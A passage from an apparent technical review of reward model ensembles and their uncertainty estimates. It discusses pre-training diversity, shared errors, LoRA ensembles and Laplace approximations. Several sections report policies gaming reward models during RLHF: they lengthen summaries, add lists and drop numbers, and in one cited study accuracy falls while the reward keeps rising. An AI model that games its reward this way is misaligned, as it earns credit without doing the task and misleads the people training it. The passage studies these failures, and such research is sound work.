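This correlation depends only on how much the true uncertainty varies between comparisons. The next table gives it for three values of s, along with the Spearman correlation under the same assumptions when log V is normally distributed. The Spearman values are slightly higher because a few errors very close to zero distort the logarithms more than the ranks.

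| s | Typical factor by which posterior standard deviations vary | Correlation of the logarithms | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Suppose we guess that, of two comparisons, the one with the larger spread has the larger error. If s = 1, this guess would be right 66 percent of the time even with a perfect posterior. With the 42-member ensemble, it is right about 62 percent of the time. If s were 0.75, the measured correlation of 0.36 would be the highest possible.

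We can roughly estimate s from the effect of ensemble size. A variance estimated from a few members is noisy, and the noise lowers the correlation. If the members' predictions are roughly normal, the logarithm of a variance estimated from 3 members has a noise variance of 1.64, compared with 0.05 for 42 members. The noise multiplies the correlation by about s/√(s² + noise variance). The observed rise from 0.25 to 0.36 fits s ≈ 1.2, for which a perfect posterior would give a Spearman correlation of about 0.5.

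This estimate relies on only two published correlations and takes s from the ensemble's own spread, so it could be far off. It still suggests that the ensembles fell short of a posterior, but by much less than a comparison with 1 implies.

Rasmussen and colleagues propose a better way to find the maximum. They draw simulated errors from the predicted uncertainties, usually 1,000 times, and calculate the average correlation. For nine models of a molecular property, the measured correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.14, and the simulated ones from 0.18 to 0.21. The same simulation would work for a reward model ensemble.

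### Whether shared pre-training is to blame

Gleave and Irving suspected that a shared backbone makes the ensemble members too similar, but their experiments could not confirm this because the members shared a backbone in every ensemble they tested. A control ensemble would need members from separate pre-training runs, which Eisenstein and colleagues later trained.

A low correlation is also only weak evidence that the members are too similar, because the correlation would stay the same if every spread shrank by the same factor. Shared pre-training lowers the correlation only if it shrinks the spread more on some comparisons than on others, as in the earlier example with accuracy and formality, or if it causes the members to make the same errors. Such errors make the ensemble less accurate without increasing its spread.

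*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.65 between two reward models' errors when they score a small language model's responses. If the errors have equal variance, the expected squared difference between the two scores is only 35 percent of what it would be with independent errors. The estimate treats a stronger reward model's scores as the truth, so any mistake by that model counts as an error shared by the other two. The correlation may be different if errors are measured against human preferences.

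Pre-training is not the only possible source of shared errors. The members of a fine-tune ensemble also have the same architecture and learn from the same comparisons, and pre-training them separately would not change that.

The test may miss some of these errors because it measures error against the oracle. If the oracle and the ensemble members come from the same pre-trained model and all overrate long summaries, the ensemble's measured error will be close to zero, although human raters would disagree with both. The test measures how well the spread predicts distance from the oracle, and the spread could predict distance from human preferences less well.

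### What a coverage test would add

With the oracle, we can check the size of the spread as well as the ranking. We can convert the oracle's probability q into a reward difference, log(q/(1 − q)), and count how often it falls inside the ensemble's 95 percent interval. If the members are posterior samples and the posterior is roughly normal, the interval should contain it for 95 percent of the comparisons. The interval is the mean plus or minus 2.04 standard deviations for 42 members, and plus or minus 3.04 for five, because five samples give a less certain estimate of the spread.

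In a large ensemble, coverage would fall to about 67 percent if the spread were half as large as it should be, and to about 16 percent if it were a tenth as large. The Spearman correlation would not change, so coverage would be a more direct test of the idea that fine-tuned members are too much alike.

Overall coverage can still hide errors that cancel out. Rasmussen and colleagues simulated errors that were 25 percent too large where the predicted uncertainty was low and 20 percent too small where it was high. Together, the errors looked almost perfectly consistent with the predicted uncertainties. They recommend grouping predictions by uncertainty and comparing the typical error with the predicted standard deviation in each group. For reward models, this would show whether the spread is too small mainly on comparisons unlike the training data.

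Gleave and Irving do not report coverage. *RewardUQ* runs a similar test on the upper and lower bounds of preference probabilities. It groups comparisons by their upper bound and adds a penalty if the share of preferred responses in a group exceeds the group's average upper bound. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters had penalties below 0.01 on RewardBench, and the penalties differed little between the ensembles and the other methods.

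However, this test is easy to pass, so a low penalty does not establish that the spread is the right size. Bounds of 0 and 1 would have no penalty. The ensemble whose members all predict 0.70 would also have none, even though its interval has zero width. The researchers also chose their training settings partly by requiring a penalty below 0.01 on validation data.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published an exact repeat of the oracle test on larger reward models. The closest match is *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* by Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026). They fine-tuned five copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model only slightly larger than Gleave and Irving's largest. Each copy had a new random head and its own set of about 10,000 comparisons, and no two sets shared a prompt. A much larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labeled the comparisons.

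On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the ensemble agreed with the label 92.0 percent of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance, and 59.4 percent of the time in the tenth with the highest. If we pick one wrong and one right prediction at random, the wrong one has the higher variance 67 percent of the time.

These results look better than those of 2022, but they measure something different. Formenti and colleagues had a single yes-or-no label for each comparison, so they counted a prediction as wrong whenever it disagreed with the label. Even a perfect model makes many such errors on close comparisons. The variance of a probability also tends to be highest near 0.5, so it partly identifies close comparisons rather than gaps in what the ensemble has learned. The distance of the average prediction from 0.5 identified errors better than the variance did (71 percent versus 67).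 A single reward model can also provide this distance, so the experiment does not show that the variance adds useful information.

The choice of texts may matter more than the size of the model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models with different seeds on labels from a gold reward model. The correlation between their disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to find disagreement. In the second group, responses with more disagreement usually had lower gold scores. We cannot compare these correlations with 0.36, because the gold score measures quality and not the reward models' error. But the contrast fits the calculation above, in which a wider range of uncertainty makes a higher correlation possible. An ensemble that does little to help rank ordinary summaries may still identify the extreme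 outputs that over-optimization produces.

### Proposals for better uncertainty estimates

Gleave and Irving point out that they studied only one task. Summaries of Reddit posts are a fairly narrow kind of text, so any method may struggle to beat random selection there. They suggest estimating the best possible result by repeatedly choosing whichever comparison most improves accuracy on held-out data. If even this greedy selection barely beat random selection, the failure of active learning would not be evidence against the ensemble.

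They also suggest that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough, because the correlation rose with ensemble size. But with 42 members, little sampling noise remains in the variance. By the noise calculation, adding any number of similar members would raise the correlation only from 0.36 to about 0.37.

They also propose a linear hypermodel, which learns a linear map from a short random vector to the weights of a network, so each new random vector gives a new ensemble member. With a vector of 10 numbers, it takes about as much memory as 11 networks but can generate any number of members. These members would help only if they differed in more useful ways than ordinary fine-tuned copies do.

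Developers could also save a great deal of memory by fine-tuning only the bias terms, the constants that a network adds at each layer, and sharing all the other weights between members. But this would keep the members even closer to the pre-trained model, and Gleave and Irving think this closeness causes the problem.

The proposals that follow most directly from their conjecture change the pre-training. A developer could build uncertainty into the pre-trained model, for example with dropout, or pre-train several smaller language models separately and fine-tune one reward model from each. Of these options, only separate pre-training removes the shared starting point.

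## Separate pre-training runs against separate fine-tuning runs

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the control experiment that Gleave and Irving lacked. They pre-trained T5, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. No run completed a full pass through the corpus, so each network saw different text from the same source.

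They then fine-tuned each pre-trained network five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. TL;DR uses the comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues, and Helpfulness uses comparisons of an AI assistant's replies. XSum/NLI rewards news summaries that say only what the article supports, and its reward models learn from labels on individual texts.

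"Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking" compares fine-tune ensembles, which have five models from one pre-training run, with pre-train ensembles, which have one model from each of five runs. Both kinds of ensemble have the same number of members, architecture and preference data, so a consistent difference between them must come from pre-training.

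### How reward models score one another's choices

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out examples, averaging 71.4 percent on TL;DR and 69.2 percent on Helpfulness at 3 billion parameters.

Differences appeared once a reward model had to pick from many responses. The policy wrote 64 summaries of each post, one reward model picked the summary with its highest score, and the other 24 models scored that summary too. These are the average rewards on TL;DR:

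| Parameters | Unselected summary | Best of 64, scored by the model that picked it | Scored by models from the same pre-training run | Scored by models from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At 3 billion parameters, selecting summaries with one reward model raised the reward by 2.21 when measured by that model, 1.96 when measured by models with the same pre-training, and 1.68 when measured by models with different pre-training. The first figure looks too high because selection favours summaries that the selecting model overrates, and models with the same pre-training overrate many of the same summaries.

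If we take reward models from other pre-training runs as the better guide, the model that picked the reply overstated the reward by 0.53. An ensemble fine-tuned from that model's own pre-training run could reveal 0.25 of this error, a little under half. At 220 million parameters, it could reveal only 27 percent. On Helpfulness, with the best of 32 replies, the proportion rises from 36 percent for the smallest models to 59 percent for the largest. On these figures, shared pre-training hides a smaller part of the error in larger models, although, as Eisenstein and colleagues stress, the gap between the two groups of models does not disappear with scale.

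Reward models also picked the same summary more often if they shared a pre-training run. Choosing from 64 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models agreed in 43 percent of cases if they shared pre-training and in 26 percent if they did not. For the 220-million-parameter models, the figures were 59 and 30 percent. Random picks would agree in under 2 percent of cases.

During reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled five summaries per post from the policy every 2,000 steps and calculated the rank correlation between the scores of each pair of reward models. The average correlation fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was substantially lower for pairs from different pre-training runs. In an approximate posterior, disagreement should grow like this as the policy moves away from the labelled text. But policies also tend to produce less varied text during reinforcement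 learning. If the five summaries become more alike, their rankings get noisier even when the reward models' uncertainty hasn't grown, so part of the fall may not be due to unfamiliar text.

### Better outputs from more diverse members

To see whether the extra diversity helps, Eisenstein and colleagues used each ensemble's mean score for best-of-n. A larger reward model, built on the public T5-XXL network and fine-tuned on the same data, served as the judge. The table shows how often it preferred the selected response to an ordinary response from the original policy, in percent:

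| Task and size | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pre-train ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The pre-train ensemble outperformed the fine-tune ensemble in every row. Its gain over a single model was more than twice as large as the fine-tune ensemble's on TL;DR, but less than twice as large on Helpfulness. An ensemble of five separately pre-trained models with 770 million parameters each did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model on TL;DR and slightly better on Helpfulness.

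These results measure the quality of the averaged score. Subtracting the members' standard deviation from the mean made little difference. The experiment shows that separately pre-trained members make more independent errors, which averaging can cancel, but it doesn't test whether the spread of their scores matches that of a posterior.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does, and over-optimization becomes visible. With 770-million-parameter reward models on TL;DR, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average reward from 1.51 to 1.43 for single models and from 1.66 to 1.56 for fine-tune ensembles, but raised it from 1.85 to 2.04 for pre-train ensembles. At 220 million parameters, the reward fell for all three, though least for pre-train ensembles. At 3 billion, it rose for all three, and both kinds of ensemble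 scored about 2.36 at the weaker penalty. Policies trained with the same penalty can still differ in KL divergence, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that pre-train ensembles gave a better overall trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it might share their mistakes. The researchers therefore also asked PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not seen the comparisons, which of two responses was better. For best-of-n on TL;DR, its choices confirmed the advantage of pre-train ensembles. On Helpfulness, both kinds of ensemble beat single models, but the difference between the two kinds was not significant.

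Over-optimization in reinforcement learning also appeared worse when PaLM-2 was the judge than when T5-XXL was, with PaLM-2 win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. The T5-XXL judge came from its own pre-training run, so a run shared with the reward models cannot explain the difference. A likely cause is that the T5-XXL judge and the reward models were trained on the same comparisons, although PaLM-2 has biases of its own.

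### The same advantage in image models

Three years earlier, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, found a similar advantage in image classification. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each. A single network averaged 70.6 percent accuracy. Ensembles built by repeatedly fine-tuning that network reached 74.9 percent, and ensembles built from 15 networks with different pre-training seeds reached 76.5 percent.

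Only part of this 1.6-point difference comes from pre-training. The researchers tried four learning-rate schedules on each of the 15 networks but kept the settings fixed when they varied only the fine-tuning seed. Varying the settings on a single pre-trained network gave 75.6 percent, which leaves 0.9 points for the pre-training seeds.

Mustafa and colleagues also tested ensembles on altered and unusual photographs. Ensembles whose members differed in pre-training beat those whose members differed in fine-tuning settings by an average of 2.2 points on these photographs, and by much less on ordinary test images. This supports the view that diversity from pre-training matters most away from the training data. However, the members were specialists in different kinds of image, and most had started as copies of one general network, each then trained on a particular slice of the data. Training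 on different data can apparently create useful diversity even after members have shared a long period of training.

Reward models also retain differences from pre-training when their base models differ in more than the random seed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma by having them score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

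Across 54 prompts, Llama-based reward models tended to favour words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones words about relationships. The researchers traced this difference to the probabilities that the pre-trained language models assigned to the same words. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. Five fine-tuned copies of Gemma would probably all rank love above freedom, and their small spread would make it seem that the comparison data had determined that ranking. One-word answers are an artificial test, but they isolate preferences that came from the pre-trained model rather than from the raters.

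### Errors that all the members share

Separate pre-training did not stop policies from learning bad habits. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against pre-train ensembles of 770-million-parameter models, and against each member alone, and found five habits that the ensembles failed to prevent:

- On Helpfulness, the share of answers containing a list rose to about 50 percent. In the preference data, it was about 8 percent for preferred and rejected answers alike.
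- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, far beyond the range that raters had compared.
- The longest passage that a summary copied from the post also doubled.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter.
- They also dropped numbers.

Ensemble members can agree and all be wrong. Suppose the comparisons cover summaries of 80 to 140 characters, and raters tend to prefer the longer one. Every member learns a reward that rises by about 0.02 per character, with a standard deviation of 0.002 across members. For a summary of 280 characters against one of 140, they predict a reward difference of 2.8, which implies a 94 percent chance that the longer one is preferred, and the standard deviation of that difference is only 0.28. If raters dislike anything over 150 characters, every member is wrong because they all extend the same trend. Eisenstein and colleagues make the general point that ensembles can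 estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data.

The lists are harder to explain, since the labels show no overall preference for them. The reward models may have learned to reward something that lists usually have, such as the appearance of thoroughness. Policies trained against three of the five members alone produced about the same share of lists as the policy trained against the ensemble, so averaging did not protect against this.

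The missing numbers are a different sort of failure. A summary without figures cannot contain a wrong figure, so the members may be correct to score it as supported by the article. The reward does not measure whether the summary is informative. Better uncertainty estimates for factual support would not help, because there is little to be uncertain about. Pre-train and fine-tune ensembles performed about equally on this task, and the researchers suspect that all the models had learned the same simple strategy of rewarding short outputs.

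Unanimous approval is good evidence that a response is good only if the members would probably have disagreed about a bad one. Suppose each of five reward models approves 80 percent of good responses and 20 percent of bad ones. If they err independently, unanimous approval multiplies the odds that a response is good by (0.8/0.2)⁵, or 1,024. Suppose instead that one bad response in ten has a feature that all five wrongly reward, and that they err independently on all other responses, with each still approving 20 percent of bad responses overall. All five then approve about 10 percent of the bad responses and 33 percent of the good ones, so unanimous approval multiplies the odds by only 3.3.

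The members' individual accuracy is the same in both cases, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference. Optimization also makes the shared error more common, because a policy that learns to produce the feature will put it in far more than one bad response in ten. Unanimous approval is then even weaker evidence that a response is good.

Models from different developers share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though for 98.4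 percent of questions at least one model gave the right answer.

These models answered questions rather than scoring responses, but a closer test gave a similar result. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems and was rewarded according to how strongly four models from different families endorsed its solutions. One of the four was the learning model itself, and the other three were fixed. Averaging their judgements made the reward smoother, and accuracy improved at first. With further training, accuracy fell while the average reward kept rising. The four models had no training on preference comparisons, so they weren't a typical reward model ensemble, but the result shows that separate pre-training on different data does not guarantee different weaknesses.

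### What disagreement can and cannot show

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives an exact way to separate errors that show up as disagreement between ensemble members from errors that the members share. The paper studies next-token prediction, where a language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Part of the model's cross-entropy loss, E, is irreducible because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The rest is reducible, and for a calibrated model it measures epistemic uncertainty.

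To combine the members, they average the log probabilities and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average reducible loss of the members then splits in two:

average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E).

The first term on the right is zero when all members agree, and we can calculate it from their predictions without knowing the truth. The second is the error that remains after averaging. Members share this error, so we can't detect it from their disagreement.

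The same identity holds for reward models. With only two possible labels, averaging log probabilities and rescaling gives exactly the logistic function of the average reward difference. To see what it implies, take the earlier example in which the longer summary was always the more accurate one. Three members now compare a long, inaccurate summary with a short, accurate one, and they put the reward difference in favour of the long one at 1, 2 and 3. The true difference is 2 if raters care about length and −2 if they care about accuracy:

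| | Raters care about length | Raters care about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average reducible loss of a member | 0.036 | 1.559 |
| Visible as disagreement | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Shared by all members | 0 | 1.523 |

The members' disagreement is the same in both columns because it depends only on their predictions. It accounts for all of their error in the first column and about 2 percent in the second.

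Bayesian methods have this limit as well, so an ensemble could match its posterior perfectly and still be confidently wrong. A posterior gives probability only to the reward functions that the model family and prior allow. In the example of the overlong summaries, no linear function of length can rise and then fall, so even exact posterior samples from a linear model would agree on the wrong answer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute much of the invisible part in language models to this kind of limited capacity.

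They estimated the visible part for public language models, from 7 million to 9.7 billion parameters, that developers had trained several times with different seeds. It was only about 5 to 15 percent of the reducible loss. The percentage depends on E, which nobody knows exactly. For the largest of these models, the estimate of 14 percent would fall to 9 percent at the low end of E's plausible range.

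Disagreement shrinks slowly as models grow. Across model families, it scaled as the number of parameters raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, so a tenfold increase in size reduces it by 17 to 37 percent. The invisible part fell faster, by roughly 32 to 53 percent for the same increase, so the visible share rose with size. It is unclear whether the trend continues in much larger models.

Disagreement was also higher on unfamiliar text, and could be several times as high on chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal proofs as on ordinary web text. After an early phase of training, more data hardly changed the disagreement. In simple statistical models, posterior variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data, so this is another reason to check before treating an ensemble's spread as posterior variance.

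### Branching from a common training run

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how diversity depends on how much training members share. They trained small byte-level language models, with up to 170 million parameters, on 200 bytes of educational web text per parameter. After 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes per parameter, they copied the weights and optimizer state and trained the copy on the remaining text in a different order. They then compared the disagreement between the original and the copy with the disagreement between two models that had different initial weights and data orders throughout.

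The table gives the fraction of independent disagreement that remained at the end of training:

| Shared part of training | 2.7 million parameters | 170 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 90 percent | 91 percent |
| 2.5 percent | 84 percent | 83 percent |
| 12.5 percent | 66 percent | 69 percent |
| 62.5 percent | 25 percent | 38 percent |

The pairs in the top row had identical initial weights and still kept about nine tenths of the disagreement, so sharing initial weights does little by itself to reduce disagreement. The reduction comes from the training that members share.

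On recent web text, the lost fraction was close to

0.857 (b/T)^0.445,

where b is the amount of training before the branch and T is the total. This is roughly a square-root law, which means that diversity disappears early. Sharing the first half of training loses about 63 percent of the disagreement. For a five-member ensemble, that would save 40 percent of the training cost. The evidence behind the formula is thin, since each model size had only one original run and one independent run for comparison.

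We can't use this law to calculate the diversity of an ensemble of fine-tuned reward models, because such ensembles lie outside its range. Fine-tuning on preferences typically uses far less than 1 percent as much text as pre-training, so the models share almost all of their training. If they shared all of it, the formula would give an 86 percent loss of diversity, but the true loss would be 100 percent because the models would be identical.

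Fine-tuning also differs from continued pre-training by introducing a new objective and often a randomly initialized reward head, which may restore some diversity. The 3-billion-parameter reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues shared all of their pre-training, yet they gave their highest scores to different summaries out of 64 more than half of the time. Agreement did not increase with reward model size, although larger language models disagree less about the next token. The two measures are not directly comparable, because which of 64 similar summaries scores highest can depend on very small differences in reward.

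The split into visible and invisible error also holds for rewards because it is an identity rather than an empirical law. The branching result supports only a qualitative prediction for rewards, that members which separate earlier in training should disagree more. The exponents and percentages describe average predictions on text that no policy had optimized, so they are weak evidence about the responses that matter most for over-optimization.

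A direct test would be to branch a pre-training run at several points, fine-tune a reward model from each branch, and measure how much the models overrate their own best-of-n choices. Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pre-trained networks, which could serve as the fully independent members for comparison. An oracle with known label probabilities, like the one Gleave and Irving used, would also make it possible to measure the overrating that comparing ensemble members can't reveal, except for any errors the oracle shares with the ensemble.

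## Cheaper members, added diversity and other approximate posteriors

Pre-training each member separately makes an ensemble's members more independent, but few developers can afford it, and even fine-tuned copies of one network take a lot of memory and compute. Much of the work on reward uncertainty therefore uses members that share most of their weights and have only a small separate part each, or computes a spread from a single trained model. These methods need much less memory and compute, but each restricts what can differ between members, so a small spread may reflect the design more than the comparisons.

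### Small heads with a pull towards their random start

One common design runs each prompt and response through a frozen backbone once and scores the resulting hidden vector h with many small heads. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each a network with two layers of 128 units and its own random starting weights. For head k, it minimizes

L(θₖ) + (λ/d) ‖θₖ − θ̃ₖ‖² + γ × average of (rₖ(x, y⁺) + rₖ(x, y⁻))²,

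where L is the average cross-entropy loss, d is the number of weights in the head and θ̃ₖ is the head's random start. The last term is the centering penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues. The middle term pulls each head towards its own start, as in anchored ensembling, to keep the heads from becoming too similar.

Heads with hidden layers can also reach different solutions that fit the comparisons about equally well. Linear heads would end at the same weights in every direction that the comparisons cover, as the plain ensemble did in the earlier example.

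The pull approximates a posterior only if its strength matches the spread of the random starts. Multiplying the loss by the number of comparisons n shows that λ implies a prior variance of d/(2nλ) for each weight, where d is the number of weights in a head. On the smallest Qwen3 backbone, whose hidden vector has 1,024 entries, d is roughly 150,000. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 1, the largest value that *RewardUQ* tried, the implied prior standard deviation is about 1.1. The first layer's starting weights have a standard deviation of only 0.04, and λ would have to be about 700 to match it. The pull is therefore far too weak for the heads to be samples from the posterior under the prior implied by their starting weights. For two of the ten base models, the tuned value of λ was 0, which removes the pull entirely.

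As in the two-layer model, if the backbone does not represent a difference between texts, the heads cannot disagree about that difference, whatever the value of λ.

An epistemic neural network generalizes the ensemble. Besides the text, it takes a random input called an epistemic index. Each value of the index gives one reward function, so drawing new values gives new samples. An ordinary ensemble is the special case where the index selects a member. A version that needs less compute feeds the index and the hidden vector into one small added network, which can then produce any number of reward functions. Gleave and Irving's proposed hypermodel also uses an index, but the index determines the weights directly. If the backbone is frozen, all of these functions use the same features, however many indices we draw.

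### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets members change the backbone without copying it. It leaves a pre-trained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is a d × d matrix, A has r rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 16, A and B together have 131,072 trainable weights, whereas training W₀ directly would involve 16.8 million. An ensemble stores W₀ once, plus a separate pair of small matrices, called an adapter, for each member. This saves memory but doesn't reduce the computation needed for scoring, because each adapter changes the activations and so needs its own pass through the network.

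Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA = 0 and all the adapted backbones are initially identical. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η the learning rate. Full fine-tuning would change W by −ηG in the first step. With an adapter, W stays frozen, A has no gradient in the first step and B changes by −ηGAᵀ, so W + BA changes by −ηGAᵀA. Each member thus applies the same gradient only along its own r random directions, the rows of its A.

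We can estimate how much disagreement this creates in a single linear layer. Suppose a member trains on a comparison whose features differ along one direction until its reward difference is 1, and is then tested on a pair that differs along a perpendicular direction. Full fine-tuning of this layer would have no effect on the second pair. With an adapter of rank r, the effect varies randomly across members, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√r, or 0.25 for r = 16. Members therefore disagree along directions the data don't constrain, as they should in a posterior, but the size of the disagreement depends on the rank and not on any prior belief about rewards.

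A real model has adapters in many layers, and their random effects partly cancel. If 32 layers contribute equally and independently, the standard deviation falls to 1/√(32 × 16), or about 0.04. This calculation ignores random reward heads and later changes to A, but it shows how members with very different adapters can give similar rewards.

### Forcing the adapters apart

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that plain adapter ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members were too alike. They added a term to the training objective that rewards differences between the A matrices. For each adapted layer, they stack the A matrices of all N members into one matrix with Nr rows and maximize

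‖A‖\* / ‖A‖_F.

The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far its rows extend in each independent direction. The denominator is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and dividing by it prevents the term from growing just because the weights do. Zhai and colleagues would ideally maximize the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions, but that is computationally hard, so they use the nuclear norm, a standard substitute.

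Suppose five rank-16 adapters each have perpendicular rows, and all the rows have the same length. If the adapters are identical, the stacked matrix has 16 nonzero singular values, all equal, and the ratio is √16 = 4. If each adapter's rows are also perpendicular to those of the others, the matrix has 80 equal singular values and the ratio reaches its maximum, √80 ≈ 8.94. The term therefore encourages the members to use different directions of the layer's input.

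However, random directions in a wide layer are already almost perpendicular. With d = 4,096, five random starts would have a ratio of about 8.92, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The term can therefore do little except keep the A matrices from becoming similar during training.

Ensemble members that use different directions can also give the same rewards. If the backbone encodes the length of a summary in two places, one member can use the first and another the second, and both will reward length equally on every text.

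A reward for diversity can still be part of a Bayesian method. One way to fit an approximate posterior is to maximize

expected log-likelihood + expected log-prior + entropy,

where the entropy measures how spread out the approximate distribution is. The likelihood is a sum over comparisons, so it counts for more as data accumulate, and the spread shrinks wherever the data determine the answer. The nuclear-norm term has a weight that the developer chooses, and it depends only on the A matrices. It pushes members apart just as hard in directions that thousands of comparisons cover as in directions that none do.

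The rest of the loss gives another reason to doubt a Bayesian interpretation. Zhai and colleagues average the members' rewards before applying the logistic function, so the loss constrains only the average. Three members with reward differences of −1.0, 1.1 and 3.2 have the same loss on a comparison as three members that all have a difference of 1.1. With separate training, the first member would have a high loss for preferring the wrong response. Under the joint loss, members can disagree widely even about comparisons in the training set, where posterior samples would nearly agree. This forced disagreement may be a useful warning signal, but we have no reason to treat its size as a measure of posterior uncertainty.

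The experiments give the extra term modest support. With five adapters on Llama2-7B, the term raised accuracy on comparisons of assistant replies from 71.0 to 72.0 percent, against 68.5 percent for a single fully fine-tuned model. On a much smaller OPT model trained on Reddit summaries, accuracy was 69.7 percent with or without it. Zhai and colleagues also report calibration errors, but they group comparisons by the reward difference between the preferred and rejected responses. The sign of that difference already determines whether a prediction is right, so the errors are hard to interpret.

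They then trained one policy against each ensemble and tracked the spread as the policies moved away from their starting point. The plain ensemble's spread rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50, then hardly distinguished good summaries from over-optimized ones. With the diversity term, the spread rose more gradually throughout. This makes it more useful for detecting unfamiliar text, but doesn't show that the spread matches the size of the reward models' errors.

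### One Gaussian in place of several members

A developer can also compute uncertainty from one trained model. The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a normal distribution centered on the most probable weights θ\*. Near that peak,

log p(θ | D) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ\*)ᵀ H (θ − θ\*),

where the Hessian H measures how sharply the log posterior curves in each direction. The covariance of the weights is then H⁻¹, so weights that the data determine closely get a small variance.

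For a linear head on a frozen backbone, with a normal prior of precision λ on each weight,

H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)ᵀ + λI,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the label in comparison i. The reward for a response with hidden vector h has variance hᵀH⁻¹h. This Bayesian linear head involves no random starts and no members. In the earlier example with accuracy and formality, this method gives the standard deviations in the table's posterior row, 0.22 for accuracy and 1.00 for formality, which no plain ensemble matched.

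*RewardUQ* leaves out the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to avoid recomputing H in full whenever a new label arrives. Each factor is at most one quarter, so omitting them overstates how much each comparison reveals. In the example, the standard deviation for accuracy would fall from 0.22 to 0.10, while that for formality would stay at 1.00. The formulas in *RewardUQ* also fit the head to the average loss but compute H from the sum, so the fit in effect uses a prior n times tighter than the uncertainty estimate does.

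The variance of a single response's reward also includes uncertainty that cancels when two responses are compared, much like the arbitrary constant C(x). Suppose every text has a feature with the value 1, and summary A is one unit more accurate than summary B. The shared feature's weight cannot be learned from the comparisons because it cancels in every difference. With a prior standard deviation of 1 for that weight, A's reward is 1.04 ± 1.02 and B's is 0 ± 1.00. These ranges overlap, although the reward difference is 1.04 ± 0.22, which clearly favours A. Computing the variance from h_A − h_B removes the shared uncertainty.

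Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the Laplace approximation to the weights of a LoRA adapter. The reward is not linear in those weights, so they approximate it near θ\* by

r(x, y) ≈ r\*(x, y) + gᵀ(θ − θ\*),

where r\* is the trained model's reward and g is its gradient with respect to the adapter weights. The variance is then gᵀH⁻¹g. The linear head is the special case where g equals h. Because adapters change the backbone, this version can be uncertain about features as well as about how to weigh them.

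The method covers only the region around one peak, or mode, of the posterior. A normal distribution around one of McCoy and colleagues' models that relied on shared words may give almost no probability to one that used word order, even if both fit the data equally well. H depends only on the curvature at θ\*, so it cannot show whether there are other peaks.

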